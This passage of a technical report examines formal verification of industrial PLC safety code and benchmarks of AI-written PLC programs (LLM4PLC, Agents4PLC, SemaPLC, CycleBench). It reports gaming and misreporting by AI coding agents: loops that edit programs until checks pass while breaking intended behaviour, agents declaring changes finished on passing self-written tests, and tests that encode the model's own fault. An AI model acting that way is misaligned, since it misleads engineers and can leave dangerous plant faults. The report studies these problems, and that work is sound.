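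### Checking another laboratory's program

GSI is building an accelerator facility, FAIR, where a Personnel Access System keeps people out of areas exposed to the beam. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes how CERN verified the system's program for GSI. GSI's safety engineers wrote the requirements because they knew the installation best. One CERN team wrote the program, and another checked it with PLCverif. The second team reported each discrepancy to the GSI engineers, who worked out the cause with the programmers. The team then checked the new version, and the process was repeated until no discrepancies remained.

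Splitting the work makes it less likely that the same misreading ends up in both the program and the properties. IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industry, recommends this kind of independence.

There was also a practical reason. Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues write in an earlier paper on the project, *Working Together for Safer Systems*, that in their experience PLC developers do not yet use formal verification and mostly lack the background for it. This is perhaps too pessimistic, since some of CERN's own developers had learned to find and fix faults in the library blocks with PLCverif without help from specialists.

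The separation at GSI was incomplete because CERN helped GSI formalise its requirements. A misreading by the checkers could therefore still have ended up in a property unnoticed.

Siemens' library functions caused another difficulty, because the company hides their code. One of them, FDBACK, raises an error when a feedback signal stays wrong for longer than a set time. The team ran FDBACK in Siemens' simulator, recorded its outputs in six tables of 25 scans each, and wrote about 100 lines of code to reproduce its behavior. PLCverif then confirmed that the replacement matched the tables. The replacement may still differ from FDBACK in situations that nobody simulated, and any proof about a program that uses FDBACK assumes that such differences don't affect the result.

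### Faults in the program and faults in the requirements

For one part of the access system, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues sorted the 26 discrepancies by what turned out to be wrong:

| What was wrong | Number | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The specification; the program already did what the safety engineers wanted | 9 | The specification |
| The program | 8 | The program |
| The wording of the specification, such as a misspelt variable or an uncovered case | 9 | The specification |

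The program changed in 8 cases and the specification in 18. Even not counting corrections to wording, about a third of the discrepancies led to a changed requirement. In the magnet-test program, 4 of the 12 problems, also a third, came from the specification. Both samples are small, but Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found that incomplete requirements were the most common type of discrepancy across CERN's projects. A failed check is therefore weak evidence against the program until somebody has also reviewed the requirement.

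The gaps are often simple. For example, one requirement sets an output when signal A is TRUE and another resets it when signal B is TRUE, but neither covers the case where both are TRUE. The output then depends on the order in which the programmer happened to write two IF statements, as it did for the pump's manual mode. Many of the faults in the code also concerned priorities, but there the programmer had changed an order that the specification did set.

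Deciding which side is wrong can itself go wrong. When a check on the OnOff block failed, CERN's experts concluded that the block behaved correctly and that its documentation was mistaken, and they corrected the documentation. In another library block, PLCverif found a condition with a missing pair of parentheses. Simplified, it looked like this:

```
Written:   X OR Y AND NOT Unacknowledged
Intended:  (X OR Y) AND NOT Unacknowledged
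```

AND binds more tightly than OR, so the last condition applied only to Y. In rare circumstances this could block a pump or other equipment. The experts dismissed the counterexample as practically impossible. Months later, after a long investigation, engineers traced a real problem in the Large Hadron Collider's cooling system to the same line. They corrected the block and proved that the fault was gone. Nearly a year later, the fault appeared again in the cooling system of another experiment, where nobody had installed the corrected version.

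Even years of checking will miss a fault if nobody writes the property that would reveal it. In *Formal verification of UNICOS-CPC PLC Baseline Objects*, Dao, a student at CERN, returned to the OnOff block, by then about 820 lines long, and checked whether it could ever order a valve to open and close at the same time. Almost any engineer would agree that it should not. Dao found three ways it could happen, each under particular settings, and reproduced the first in a simulator.

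### What the reports cannot show

These reports don't give a success rate, because the laboratories chose which programs to check and which projects to write about. Many of the authors also developed PLCverif, and an ordinary integrator without their expertise might get much less out of it. Nobody had a second team develop a comparable program without formal checks. The number of faults found doesn't show how many remained. The running times exclude the hours people spent writing requirements and interpreting counterexamples.

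Failures are probably underreported. A team that gives up because its model is too large, or because nobody can say precisely what the program should do, has little reason to publish. Darvas opens his thesis with a quotation from the computer scientist David Parnas, who observed that published success stories are themselves a sign of failure, since nobody would write papers about a method in routine use.

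Outsiders can rarely check the results either. Pakonen has put a number of real design faults online in *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking*, but in a simplified form that hides which plant they came from. A reader can reproduce the logical error but can't judge how much it mattered at the plant.

The reports show that model checking can handle real safety programs of around 10,000 lines, at least with experts involved, and that it finds serious faults in them before commissioning, but they don't show how often it would do so elsewhere.

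### Why the practice stayed rare

Such reports are rare, and Finland's nuclear industry is the main exception. VTT, a Finnish research centre, has checked nuclear plant control logic for the national regulator and the utilities since 2008. *Model-checking I&C logics* (Pakonen, 2021) reports 66 confirmed design issues by 2020. A third involved equipment acting when it should not, 30 percent depended on millisecond-scale timing, and 27 percent had improper or badly timed operator actions as a main cause. Their possible effects ranged from a failed periodic test to the loss of a safety function. Pakonen's doctoral thesis, *Practical solutions for the model-checking of fault-tolerant instrumentation and control system logics* (2025), puts the total for nuclear and rail projects at more than one hundred.

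The utility Fortum, one of VTT's clients, gave as a reason that faults found late are very expensive in a nuclear plant. Engineers can correct errors in conventional plants more or less as they go, but every design change in a nuclear plant needs approval, and major changes to safety systems need the regulator's approval. This difference also helps explain why other industries have not followed. Darvas likewise links the rare use of formal methods in industrial control to the lower stakes. For an integrator delivering a packaging line, a few days of debugging on site may be cheaper than a formal specification.

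There are also technical obstacles, including state explosion and vendors hiding the code of functions that the programs depend on. Model checkers are not built into the software in which engineers write PLC programs, so engineers have to export and import files by hand for each check. These problems look solvable, and PLCverif has already reduced some of them.

Turning the requirements into precise properties is harder. Dao found that it takes a lot of time and a deep understanding of both the program and the basics of formal methods, and few people understand both.

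### Whether AI-written code changes this

Language models reduce the work of writing programs, but that work was not what held formal checking back. If anything, they worsen the shortage of people who can state what a program should do, because the same few people now have to do this for more programs.

Still, there are reasons to expect some change. Rechecking a stored property on each new version takes almost no effort, so the property is more useful when an AI tool rewrites a block ten times in an afternoon than when an engineer edits it twice a year. This is especially true of library blocks, which many projects share.

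Language models can also do part of the checking work. In *A Verification-Aware Pipeline for Programmable Logic Controllers*, Ebrahimi Salari, Enoiu and colleagues translated 13 program units from an industrial brake control system into Python and verified all of them against written contracts. A language model drafted the framework for these contracts, while people wrote the final conditions and filled in the behaviour of vendor-specific blocks. When a proof failed, the researchers adjusted the specifications or assumptions as needed, so the study is better evidence that such checks are feasible on industrial code than that they find faults. The researchers also treated each timer as either expired or not expired, so the checks did not cover exact timing.

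GSI's division of labour would suit AI-written code quite well, with a language model replacing the programmers and people still responsible for the requirements and the check. But in nine of GSI's 26 discrepancies, the program was right and the specification was wrong. The programmers presumably understood what the safety engineers meant, from experience or from talking to them. A language model that is given only the written requirement has less information and may write something nobody wanted.

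## Benchmarks that judge AI-written code by formal properties

When a check failed at CERN, the checkers, programmers and safety engineers worked out together what to change. Since 2024, several research groups have automated part of this process. A language model writes the program, a tool checks it, and the language model repairs whatever the tool rejects. Researchers have also used model checkers to score more than a thousand finished AI-written programs.

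### Generate, check and repair

Suppose an engineer gives a language model the three-sentence requirement for the pump, along with the names and types of the inputs and outputs. The workflow then goes through these steps:

1. The language model drafts a program.
2. A compiler reads the draft. If it reports an error, the language model gets the message and edits the draft.
3. A model checker checks the compiled draft against a list of properties.
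4. If a property fails, the language model gets the counterexample and writes a new draft, which goes back to the compiler.
5. The loop ends when every property holds or when the language model has used up its attempts.

If the first draft is the original pump program, the language model can respond to the counterexample by moving the interlock to the last line, and the second draft passes.

A counterexample helps with repair because it gives the exact inputs that cause the problem. But it doesn't identify the faulty line, or what the owner wants to happen instead. The following line would also get rid of the counterexample:

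```
Pump := Run AND NOT HighLevel AND NOT Manual;
```

The pump now never runs while the tank is full, but switching to manual mode stops the pump. The model checker accepts this program unless another property requires manual mode to work. An engineer writing the program from the requirement is unlikely to make this mistake, but a language model that keeps editing until the properties hold could easily make it. Gaps in the properties therefore matter more when a model edits in a loop like this.

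The loop also treats every counterexample as a fault in the program. In GSI's access system, however, the fault was often in the specification. Without a person to notice this, such a loop would have changed correct code to match the faulty specification.

### LLM4PLC

Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, and Siemens appear to have been the first to build such a loop for PLC programs, in *LLM4PLC* (2024). The language model first turns the written specification into a plan made up of states and the conditions for moving between them. It then writes the program in Siemens' SCL, and the MATIEC compiler checks the syntax. The model gets only one compiler error at a time, because a missing semicolon can cause further errors on later lines.

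The next step uses the model checker nuXmv, which cannot read SCL and instead takes SMV, a language for describing states and transitions. PLCverif translates control programs into this kind of input automatically, but in LLM4PLC the language model writes the SMV file, including the properties, from the specification. An engineer can make corrections or supply a hand-made model.

A proof from nuXmv therefore applies to the SMV file, and nothing in the workflow guarantees that the program behaves the same way. For example, the pump program might still have its manual-mode lines at the end while the SMV file contains this line, where | means OR, & means AND and ! means NOT:

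```
next(Pump) := (next(Run) | next(Manual)) & !next(HighLevel);
```

The checker would correctly prove the interlock for this model, but the real pump would still overfill the tank in manual mode. An ordinary translator can have errors too, but its developers can find them by testing it on many programs. A language model writes a new translation each time, so a good translation of one program is weak evidence that the next will be good.

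The loop can still find real mistakes. Fakih and colleagues used it to write a program for the automated warehouse in a miniature factory. The language model's plan said that the machine should start fetching an item when someone presses the red button and it is not already holding one. The first program checked only the button. The version that came out of the compiler and nuXmv checks had the missing condition:

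```
Before:  IF "RED BTN" THEN
After:   IF "RED BTN" AND NOT componentInHand THEN
```

The first version would compile, so the correction presumably came from nuXmv. The researchers then ran the finished program on the factory's own PLC. Team members had needed an average of 12 hours to write a program for the same warehouse by hand. The language models took a few minutes, and the fine-tuned ones also required 32 hours of preparation.

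LLM4PLC's best-known result is an increase from 47 to 72 percent in "generation success rate", which is the share of programs that compile, not the share that pass verification. The test used 40 files from OSCAT, a public library of ST code. With compiler feedback, the best model, a Code Llama 34B fine-tuned on 596 other OSCAT files, reached 72.5 percent (29 of 40). LLM4PLC also reports compiler error counts and expert ratings, but not how many programs nuXmv proved or refuted.

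The expert ratings come closest to measuring whether the programs did what they should, though they are only opinions from reading the code. PLC programmers rated the code's correctness out of 10 without knowing which model had written it. GPT-4's average rose from 2.25 without the workflow to 7.75 with it, and Code Llama's rose from 2.25 to 6.5.

### Agents4PLC

In *Agents4PLC*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) applied the model checker to the program itself. They divided the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions. One looks up reference material, one plans, one writes the ST code, one debugs it, and one validates the draft by running PLCverif on it. Because PLCverif translates the program for the model checker, a language model can no longer cause a false proof by writing an SMV file that differs from the program, though PLCverif's own translation can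 still be wrong.

The user can supply the properties. Otherwise, a language model writes them from the requirement. This partly recreates LLM4PLC's problem, because the same misreading of the requirement can end up in both the program and the properties.

Automatically written properties may also be unusable. *PLCWorld* (2026), a benchmark that runs AI-written programs against simulated plants, includes an adapted version of Agents4PLC that derives properties from the requirements and discards any that are invalid. If none are left, the program proceeds without formal verification. A finished program may therefore have passed many checks or none, so users of such a workflow need to know which properties it checked.

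Liu and colleagues' original benchmark had 23 tasks and 101 properties. GPT-4o passed 8 of the 16 easy tasks and 2 of the 7 medium ones. With so few tasks, one result changes the overall pass rate by more than four percentage points. The 2026 journal version of the paper has 117 tasks.

### One test for several workflows

The results for LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC are not comparable, because LLM4PLC's are compile rates and Agents4PLC's depend on formal properties. In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran both workflows on the 117 tasks, along with AutoPLC and their own workflow, also called SemaPLC. Most of the researchers work at the appliance maker Midea or the robot maker KUKA, which uses a version of SemaPLC in its engineering software.

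Each task gives a written requirement and a list of inputs and outputs, and asks for one self-contained program or block. The tasks have 607 properties in total, or about five each, after PLC engineers corrected faults in 53 tasks. A separate judge compiles each finished program and checks it with PLCverif and nuXmv.

None of the workflows could see the judge's properties. This safeguard matters because a loop with access to them could repair a program until it passed while leaving other faults in place. The score for a workflow such as Agents4PLC therefore also depends on how well its own properties match the hidden ones.

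The table gives the percentage of tasks each workflow passed. The seven models are GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.5-Plus, and two each from DeepSeek and MiniMax. Newer models have since overtaken them.

| Workflow | Feedback while writing | Mean of seven models | Lowest model | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | Compiler, nuXmv on a model written by the language model | 30.2 | 13.7 | 44.4 |
| AutoPLC | Compiler | 62.4 | 49.6 | 79.5 |
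| Agents4PLC | Compiler, PLCverif on the program | 63.9 | 53.8 | 78.6 |
| SemaPLC without its skills and tools | None | 55.3 | 34.2 | 71.8 |
| SemaPLC | Compiler, test runs | 72.6 | 67.5 | 82.1 |

SemaPLC had the best result, passing 96 of the 117 tasks (82.1 percent). AutoPLC passed 93 with the same model. Tu and colleagues did not repeat the runs, so the three-task difference could be due to chance. SemaPLC's lead in the averages is more convincing because it came first with all seven models.

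### Whether the model checker helped

The workflows that used a model checker while writing code did not do better than the others. AutoPLC, which finds example code and repairs compiler errors, almost matched Agents4PLC on average. Agents4PLC did better with three language models, AutoPLC did better with two, and they tied with the other two. SemaPLC came first without using a model checker until the final judging.

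This is weaker evidence against formal feedback than it may seem, because the workflows also differ in their instructions, their reference material and the number of repairs they allow. A fairer test would compare Agents4PLC with and without PLCverif, but Tu and colleagues did not include one.

A model checker might also help less than expected. If Agents4PLC writes a property that the judge does not check, repairing the program to satisfy it does not improve the score, even if it makes the program safer. An inconclusive check also gives the language model no counterexample to work from.

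Formal checking in the loop also takes time. Agents4PLC typically needed 454 seconds per task, compared with 71 for SemaPLC, and Tu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to PLCverif and nuXmv. The delay might bother an engineer who waits for each draft, but a few extra minutes hardly matter for a program that will run for 20 years if they prevent even one fault.

LLM4PLC's result is harder to explain. With six of the seven models, it passed fewer tasks than SemaPLC's stripped-down version, which had no feedback. One possible reason is that the language model got the SMV file wrong. With a faulty file, nuXmv can return a counterexample that the real program would never produce, and the language model may then "repair" correct code. The low score may instead come from how LLM4PLC was tested. Fakih and colleagues had designed it for fine-tuned models and an engineer who could step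 in, but Tu and colleagues gave every workflow the same off-the-shelf models.

Some of SemaPLC's advantage also comes from fixing syntax and type errors, because a program that doesn't compile fails every property. Adding its skills and tools raised the average share of programs that compiled from 85.5 to 99.2 percent, and the share that passed from 55.3 to 72.6 percent.

### The 80 percent pass mark

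Tu and colleagues call a task a verified pass if the judge proves at least 80 percent of its properties. They took this threshold from Agents4PLC. Written as a formula:

```
V = properties proved / all properties of the task
The task passes if V ≥ 0.80
```

With one to four properties, the judge has to prove all of them. With five to nine, a program can miss one, and with ten to fourteen it can miss two. The pump shows what this can mean in practice. Suppose its task had these five properties:

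| Property | Original pump program |
|---|---|
| If the tank is not full, pressing Start without Stop runs the pump | Holds |
| The pump keeps running after the operator releases Start, unless someone presses Stop or the tank is full | Holds |
| In automatic mode, Stop stops the pump | Holds |
| In manual mode, the pump runs if the tank is not full | Holds |
| The pump never runs while the tank is full | Fails |

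The program satisfies four of the five properties, exactly 80 percent, so it would count as verified. It breaks the interlock property, and the judge would have a counterexample showing how the tank overflows. All properties count equally, whether they concern preventing an overflow or switching on a lamp.

The threshold also means that adding an easy property to a task can turn a failing program into a passing one. A program that satisfies three out of four properties scores 75 percent and fails. If somebody adds a fifth property that the program satisfies, it scores 80 percent and passes, although the program has not changed and still fails the same property.

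One practical argument for some leniency is that model checkers often can neither prove nor disprove a property, so a rule requiring proof of every property would reject many correct programs. But the 80 percent rule treats a timeout the same as a proved violation. A more sensible rule would fail any program with a proved violation of a safety requirement and report inconclusive properties separately. CERN's engineers took roughly this approach with the magnet-test program.

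The published rates do not show how many passing programs had an unproved property, or how many of those properties the programs broke. The judge may have proved every property for 82.1 percent of GPT-5.5's programs, or for far fewer.

### Programs the judge could not check

The scores can also be too low, because an inconclusive property counts as unproved. To see how often this happens, Tu and colleagues looked at a separate collection of 1,293 programs that SemaPLC had written:

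| Programs | Number | Properties | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without timers or real numbers | 916 | 4,653 | 24.3% |
| With real numbers | 345 | 1,845 | 13.0% |
| With on-delay timers | 32 | 174 | 100% |

The judge could not reach a verdict on any property of the programs with on-delay timers, mostly because the programs contained unsupported constructs or the translation failed. Real numbers, which are often difficult for model checkers, caused fewer problems. Even in programs with neither on-delay timers nor real numbers, almost a quarter of the properties received no verdict.

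The problem with timers comes from this set of tools, since Dantas and colleagues got verdicts on programs with timers from both PLCverif and ESBMC-PLC. Those were small programs that researchers had prepared for the purpose. AI-written code may use timers in more varied ways, or in a dialect that PLCverif does not fully support.

A missing verdict is better than a false one, such as the early "safe" result for the stairwell light, but it distorts the comparison between models. If a task needs an on-delay timer and the judge cannot process it, a correct program fails. A program that counts scans instead might pass, although its delay would change with the scan time. The benchmark could then score the worse solution higher. It also reveals very little about how well language models handle timing, which matters in most plants.

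A simple calculation shows how much inconclusive results could matter for the other programs. Imagine a perfect program with five properties, each of which has a 24.3 percent chance of being inconclusive, independently of the others. It passes if at most one is inconclusive:

```
0.757⁵ + 5 × 0.243 × 0.757⁴ ≈ 0.65
```

So about a third of perfect programs would fail. If the judge instead settled either all five of a program's properties or none, about a quarter would fail. If every program had at most one inconclusive property, none would fail. The published figures do not show how the inconclusive results were distributed across programs, and they come from a different collection of programs, so nobody can use them to correct the scores in the main test.

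### How many errors the checks caught

These benchmarks were designed to compare ways of writing programs. They use the model checker to judge correctness, so they cannot show how often the model checker misses a fault. Researchers would need programs whose faults they already knew from another source to measure that.

The scores show that compiling is far from enough. With SemaPLC, an average of 99.2 percent of the programs compiled and 72.6 percent passed, so roughly a quarter compiled but did not pass. Some of these must have contained errors that would reach the plant if compiling were the only check. Others may have been correct programs that the judge couldn't check. The figures on inconclusive results don't separate the two groups, because they count both proved and violated properties as "conclusive". The number of errors the judge found is therefore unknown.

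A different test on related tasks gives some idea of the possible mix of the two kinds of failure. Chen and colleagues took 90 tasks from the Agents4PLC collection, had eight models write programs for them without feedback, and compared the outputs with a reference program after every scan. About 85 percent of the programs compiled, almost the same as for SemaPLC without its skills and tools. However, 71 percent behaved like the reference, and only 55 percent passed the formal judge in Tu and colleagues' test. Inconclusive properties could explain much of this gap, but so could the different models and the corrections to the tasks. Chen and colleagues' scenarios will also have missed some faults.

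The judge can also pass a faulty program because nobody wrote the property that would expose the fault. This could be common, since the supplied properties missed most of the changes that Dantas and colleagues planted. GPT-4o's faulty shift register, for example, filled all four bits in a single scan, but it would still satisfy properties stating that a reset clears all four bits and that a set command turns them all on. Chen and colleagues point out that a property could also have caught the error, but it would have to describe the shift itself: after each pulse, every bit equals its neighbour's value from the scan before.

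## Benchmarks that run AI-written code scan by scan

A model checker evaluates only the variables named in its properties. If a correct program for the same task exists, testers can also find errors by running it and the AI-written program on the same inputs and comparing all their outputs after every scan.

### CycleBench

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues built CycleBench, a benchmark based on this idea. Each of its 301 tasks gives a language model a written requirement and a list of inputs and outputs, but not the reference program or the scenarios, which are fixed sequences of inputs. The scenarios total 61,424 scans, but most are short, and the median task has 15 scans.

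For each scan, the test software sets the inputs, moves a simulated clock forward by one scan time and runs each program once. An AI-written program passes only if every output matches the reference in every scan. Timers cause no special difficulty because they read the simulated clock.

The researchers started with reference programs, which they collected from public repositories and earlier benchmarks. When a program had no written requirements, language models drafted them from its code. Two PLC engineers then reviewed each requirement against its program. The requirements therefore probably describe the intended behaviour more completely than a customer's would.

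Eight models wrote the programs in September 2026. They worked both directly from the requirement and with adapted versions of Agents4PLC, LLM4PLC and AutoPLC, which repaired compiler errors but did no formal checking. Of the 9,632 attempts, 83.99 percent compiled and 72.07 percent behaved correctly, so about one in seven programs that compiled still failed. The table also includes CycleGen, the researchers' own workflow. Newer models have since overtaken all eight.

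| Method | Compiled, mean of eight models (%) | Passed (%) | GPT-5.5 compiled (%) | GPT-5.5 passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 84.93 | 74.63 | 96.68 | 84.39 |
| Agents4PLC, adapted | 88.21 | 76.33 | 97.67 | 85.05 |
| LLM4PLC, adapted | 90.53 | 74.42 | 99.34 | 84.05 |
| AutoPLC, adapted | 72.30 | 62.92 | 97.34 | 83.72 |
| CycleGen | 94.89 | 83.31 | 99.00 | 86.71 |

LLM4PLC got more programs through the compiler than direct generation did, but no more of them behaved correctly.

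Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *AutoPLC* to help language models write code in the dialects of particular vendors. For each vendor, it has a library of built-in functions and a collection of solved tasks. The language model plans the program, receives three similar solved tasks and a list of useful functions, writes the code, and repairs it up to three times using messages from the vendor's own compiler. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than 90 percent of the programs for 914 tasks compiled. On one Siemens library, only 15 percent compiled when the same model worked without AutoPLC.

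The researchers then ran test suites on 71 tasks for which both AutoPLC and MapCoder, a general-purpose coding workflow, had produced programs that compiled. AutoPLC passed every test on 35 of these tasks, and MapCoder on 34. Knowledge of the dialect had solved the compiling problem without making the logic noticeably better. (AutoPLC's low compile rate in CycleBench is hard to interpret, because Chen and colleagues had to replace the vendor's compiler with MATIEC.)

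Scores can be even higher when the programs are not run. *Benchmarking and validation of prompting techniques for AI-assisted industrial PLC programming* reports near-perfect scores for ST programs, based on textual similarity, language models' judgement and expert review. It leaves running the programs to future work.

### A fault that a reset hides

The shift register that GPT-4o got wrong, by overwriting each bit before passing on its old value, is one of the CycleBench tasks. In simplified form, with D0 as the input, the two programs are:

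```
Reference:       GPT-4o:
Q3 := Q2;        Q0 := D0;
Q2 := Q1;        Q1 := Q0;
Q1 := Q0;        Q2 := Q1;
Q0 := D0;        Q3 := Q2;
```

Part of the scenario looks like this:

| Scan | Event | Reference, Q0 to Q3 | GPT-4o, Q0 to Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Set | 1111 | 1111 |
| 12 | Shift with D0 = 0 | 0111 | 0000 |
| 13 | No change | 0111 | 0000 |
| 14 | Reset | 0000 | 0000 |

The outputs are wrong for two scans, and then the reset makes them correct again. Suppose each bit recorded whether a cracked bottle was at one of four stations on a conveyor. The program would have lost track of three cracked bottles, but a tester who checked only the outputs at the end of the run would find nothing wrong.

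Such recoveries are common. Chen and colleagues took 157 programs that five of the models had written directly and that ran but produced wrong outputs. In 144 of them, the outputs matched the reference again later in the same scenario. The researchers then counted how many of the 157 failures a less frequent comparison would have missed:

| Scans compared | Failures missed | Apparent pass rate (%) |
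|---|---|---|
| Every scan | 0 | 79.5 |
| Every second | 11 | 80.3 |
| Every fifth | 34 | 81.8 |
| Every tenth | 47 | 82.7 |
| Only the last | 98 | 86.1 |

The middle three rows always include the first and last scans. Comparing every fifth scan misses between 19 and 44 failures, depending on where the count starts. These gaps matter to engineers who compare a new program with plant records. According to *Trace2ST* (Chang and Khan, 2026), plant archives typically store one sample per second, which is one scan in fifty for a controller with a 20-millisecond scan.

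### What the models get wrong

One reviewer assigned each of the 157 failures to a main category:

| Kind of error | Failures | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Updating outputs | 43 | 27.4 |
| Arithmetic and boundary values | 35 | 22.3 |
| Timing and order of calls | 25 | 15.9 |
| Resets and priorities | 15 | 9.6 |
| Keeping or overwriting stored state | 14 | 8.9 |
| Detecting changes in a signal | 13 | 8.3 |
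| Starting values | 9 | 5.7 |
| Rounding | 3 | 1.9 |

A second person independently classified 40 of the failures and agreed with the original classification on 33. Most of the disagreements were about whether a failure belonged under output updates or in a narrower category, so the first row contains a fairly mixed set of failures.

One of the timing errors occurs in a program that controls a light with an off-delay timer. The program calls the timer before giving it the motion sensor's new value, so the timer uses the value from the previous scan and the light comes on one scan late. CycleBench counts the program as a failure, although nobody in a stairwell would notice the delay. Some of the failing programs would therefore be harmless in a plant, but a delay of one scan can matter where a program counts short pulses or passes signals between machines.

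Only about one in ten CycleBench failures mainly concerned resets and priorities, whereas many of the coding faults in GSI's access system concerned priorities. Language models may make different mistakes from engineers, but the CycleBench tasks are also much smaller and have fewer competing conditions.

The length of the program makes a large difference. The next table groups the tasks by the length of the reference program and averages the eight models' direct attempts:

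| Lines in the reference | Tasks | Compiled (%) | Passed (%) | Share of compiled programs that failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 75 | 90.8 | 87.2 | 4 |
| 21–40 | 145 | 88.6 | 80.4 | 9 |
| 41–80 | 54 | 72.9 | 54.6 | 25 |
| More than 80 | 27 | 72.7 | 48.6 | 33 |

Compiling is quite good evidence of correctness for the shortest programs, but among the longest, a third of those that compile are wrong. Even the longest reference program, at 170 lines, is short by industrial standards. CERN's OnOff block alone has about 820 lines.

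### Tests that the model writes itself

An engineer who needs a new program seldom has a correct one to compare it with. In CycleGen, the language model writes the tests as well as the program. It first writes up to six test cases from the requirement alone, each with inputs and expected outputs for up to ten scans. It then writes five programs in a separate conversation, without seeing the tests. Programs that don't compile get one repair attempt. CycleGen then runs the programs on the tests and returns the one with the best results, even if that program fails some tests.

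This raised the average pass rate from 74.63 to 83.31 percent but used more than nine times as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write). Most of the improvement came from making several attempts. Taking the first program that compiled, out of five, gave 79.94 percent, and repairing compiler errors brought this to 81.69. Choosing by test results added the last 1.62 points. It replaced a faulty program with a correct one in 49 cases, but replaced a correct program with a faulty one in 10 others.

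The gain was small partly because the tests were often wrong. Chen and colleagues ran the tests for 24 tasks on the reference programs. The expected outputs were right in 84 percent of scans, but 63 of the 138 usable test suites rejected the reference program at some point. In 327 of the 2,408 combinations of task and model, none of the five programs matched the reference, so no selection method could have helped.

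If a test expects the wrong result, a correct program will visibly fail it. It is worse when the program and the test contain the same error. A model that treats manual mode as overriding the high-level interlock will write the original pump program and a test that expects the pump to run when HighLevel and Manual are both TRUE. The program passes this test even though it lets the tank overflow.

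*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes this as a common-mode failure, in which two products of one interpretation fail on the same inputs. Using a second agent to write the tests helps only if it does not adopt the first agent's interpretation, for instance by looking at its code. Even then, two copies of one model may misread a sentence in the same way because they share the same training. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) adds that when a model writes tests after the code, any faulty code is part of its input, so the tests may treat the fault as correct behavior. CycleGen avoids this by writing the tests first, but the same model still interprets the requirement both times.

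Tests can also be too weak to expose a fault. In *STMutants*, Kabir, Islam and Lou (2026) planted 108 small faults in 11 ST programs and had models write tests after reading the original code. Tests by GPT-5.2 and by Claude Sonnet 4.5 each caught 93 of the faults, or 86 percent. But in a 211-line sequencer, where a fault shows only after several scans, GPT-5.2's tests caught five out of ten and Claude's caught one. These figures may overstate how well the tests work, because a test with a wrong expected output rejects every faulty version and so appears to catch the fault. Chen and colleagues counted a fault as caught only if the correct program passed the same tests, and found that 73 percent were caught.

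Newer models still rely too much on their own tests, at least in Python. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents sequences of 20 changes to real software projects and checked each change with hidden tests. The agents declared a change finished once their own tests passed, even when it was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 got 84 percent of the changes right and GPT-6 Astra 75 percent. Changes built on an undetected mistake failed about twice as often. When the models reviewed finished code, they judged it correctly only 53 percent of the time. Telling the agents only that an outside check had failed, then having them make one repair, increased the share of sequences completed from 51 to 59 percent. PLC programs also change for years after commissioning, so an unnoticed fault could affect later changes similarly.

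### SemaPLC's acceptance gate

SemaPLC, which came first in the formal benchmark, also runs its programs on tests that the language model derives from the requirement, but its model cannot declare its own work finished. The model first reads the existing project to find the variables and function blocks it has to use. The program it writes then goes through three kinds of checks: a checklist review against the requirement, compilation within the whole project, and test runs in which the agent forces inputs and observes the outputs.

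An acceptance gate, which is ordinary software, then decides whether the program is finished. It compares each reported pass with the log of what the tools did and does not count a pass without a matching entry. If a check fails, the model can repair the program, at most twice per check. Any edit cancels all earlier results, so every check has to run again. This is worthwhile even after a one-line change, since moving one line was enough to defeat the pump's interlock. When the repairs or the budget run out, SemaPLC reports the task as incomplete and lists the unresolved checks for an engineer.

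Chen and colleagues tested a reconstruction of SemaPLC, using GPT-4o, on CycleBench. Its gate accepted 75 of the 301 programs, and 69 of these (92 percent) matched the reference. Without SemaPLC, GPT-4o passed 73 percent of all tasks. Acceptance was therefore some evidence that a program was correct, although the accepted tasks may also have been the easier ones. The gate did not accept another 69 correct programs because a check had failed, had not run or was out of date. The researchers' limit of 12 model calls per task may have contributed to this.

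### Logic for existing plant projects

CycleBench tasks are self-contained, but most real control code has to fit into a larger project, so Tu and colleagues (August 2026) also tested SemaPLC on 65 tasks based on plant descriptions from ABB, a maker of control systems. Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025) had written ten such descriptions in *Spec2Control*, modelled on commercial ones, for plants such as a fertiliser factory. In each task, the model writes the logic for one section of a plant using existing function blocks.

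The dynamic score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many output records match those of a hidden reference program. Each task has up to six scenarios, including normal operation, measurements beyond their limits and inverted Boolean inputs. A program that does not run scores zero. Averaged over seven language models, SemaPLC scored 52.2, AutoPLC 31.4, Agents4PLC 30.3 and LLM4PLC 22.4. With GPT-5.5, however, SemaPLC led Agents4PLC only narrowly, by 65.4 to 63.6.

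All of GPT-5.5's programs compiled in SemaPLC, so the model lost about a third of the score to missing or wrong outputs. The true error rate may be higher, because the records contain only a sample of the scans, and outputs whose names mark them as alarms or faults do not count.

For one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the researchers added the checks one at a time:

| Checks while writing | Compiled (%) | Dynamic score | Model requests per task |
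|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 23.1 | 8.9 |
| Requirement review | 70.8 | 30.3 | 14.6 |
| Review and compiler | 83.1 | 43.7 | 25.5 |
| Review, compiler and test runs | 84.6 | 54.1 | 47.8 |

The score more than doubled, but much of the increase came from getting programs to run and produce outputs at all. Without checks, 74.7 percent of the output comparisons failed because there was no running program or the output was missing. With all the checks, this fell to 21.5 percent. Wrong values rose from 2.1 to 24.4 percent because the checks exposed errors that had previously been hidden. Of those 24.4 points, 17.3 came from scenarios in which a measurement was beyond its limits. There may have been more scenarios of this kind, but they are also the situations for which engineers write interlocks.

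### Two faults in a refinery

One of the 65 tasks concerns a coking refinery. When the flow is low, the program should use a setpoint, or target value, of 500. When the flow transmitter fails, it should use 2,500, and the transmitter fault has priority. In simplified form, Agents4PLC's program did this:

```
IF TransmitterFault THEN Setpoint := 2500; END_IF;
IF LowFlow THEN Setpoint := 500; END_IF;
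```

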